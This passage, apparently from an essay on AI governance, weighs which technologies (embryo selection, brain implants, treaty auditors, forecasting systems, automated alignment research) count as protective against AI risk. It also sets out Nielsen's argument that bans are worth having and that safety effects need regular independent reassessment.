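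Embryo selection does fairly well by this standard. It contributes almost nothing to AI research for 20 years. If a halt is still in force when the children grow up, many of them could work on safety without a race. Without a halt, they would probably be too late to help. Brain implants look worse, because research on how the brain works could help AI developers first.

Treaty auditors and fact-checkers are the AI advisers that most clearly count as protective technology. Forecasting systems and automated alignment research are harder to classify, because both could also speed up AI development. Automated alignment research is much more likely to be protective under an enforced ceiling like Plan A's, which would stop developers from using the same ability to build something more dangerous.

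Nielsen also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. A ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined developers, and public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Because a technology's effect on safety can change, Nielsen wants independent people to reassess it regularly. A ministry that funded a forecasting system as a safety measure in 2026 might find by 2028 that AI developers were its main users, and would then have a good reason to stop funding it.
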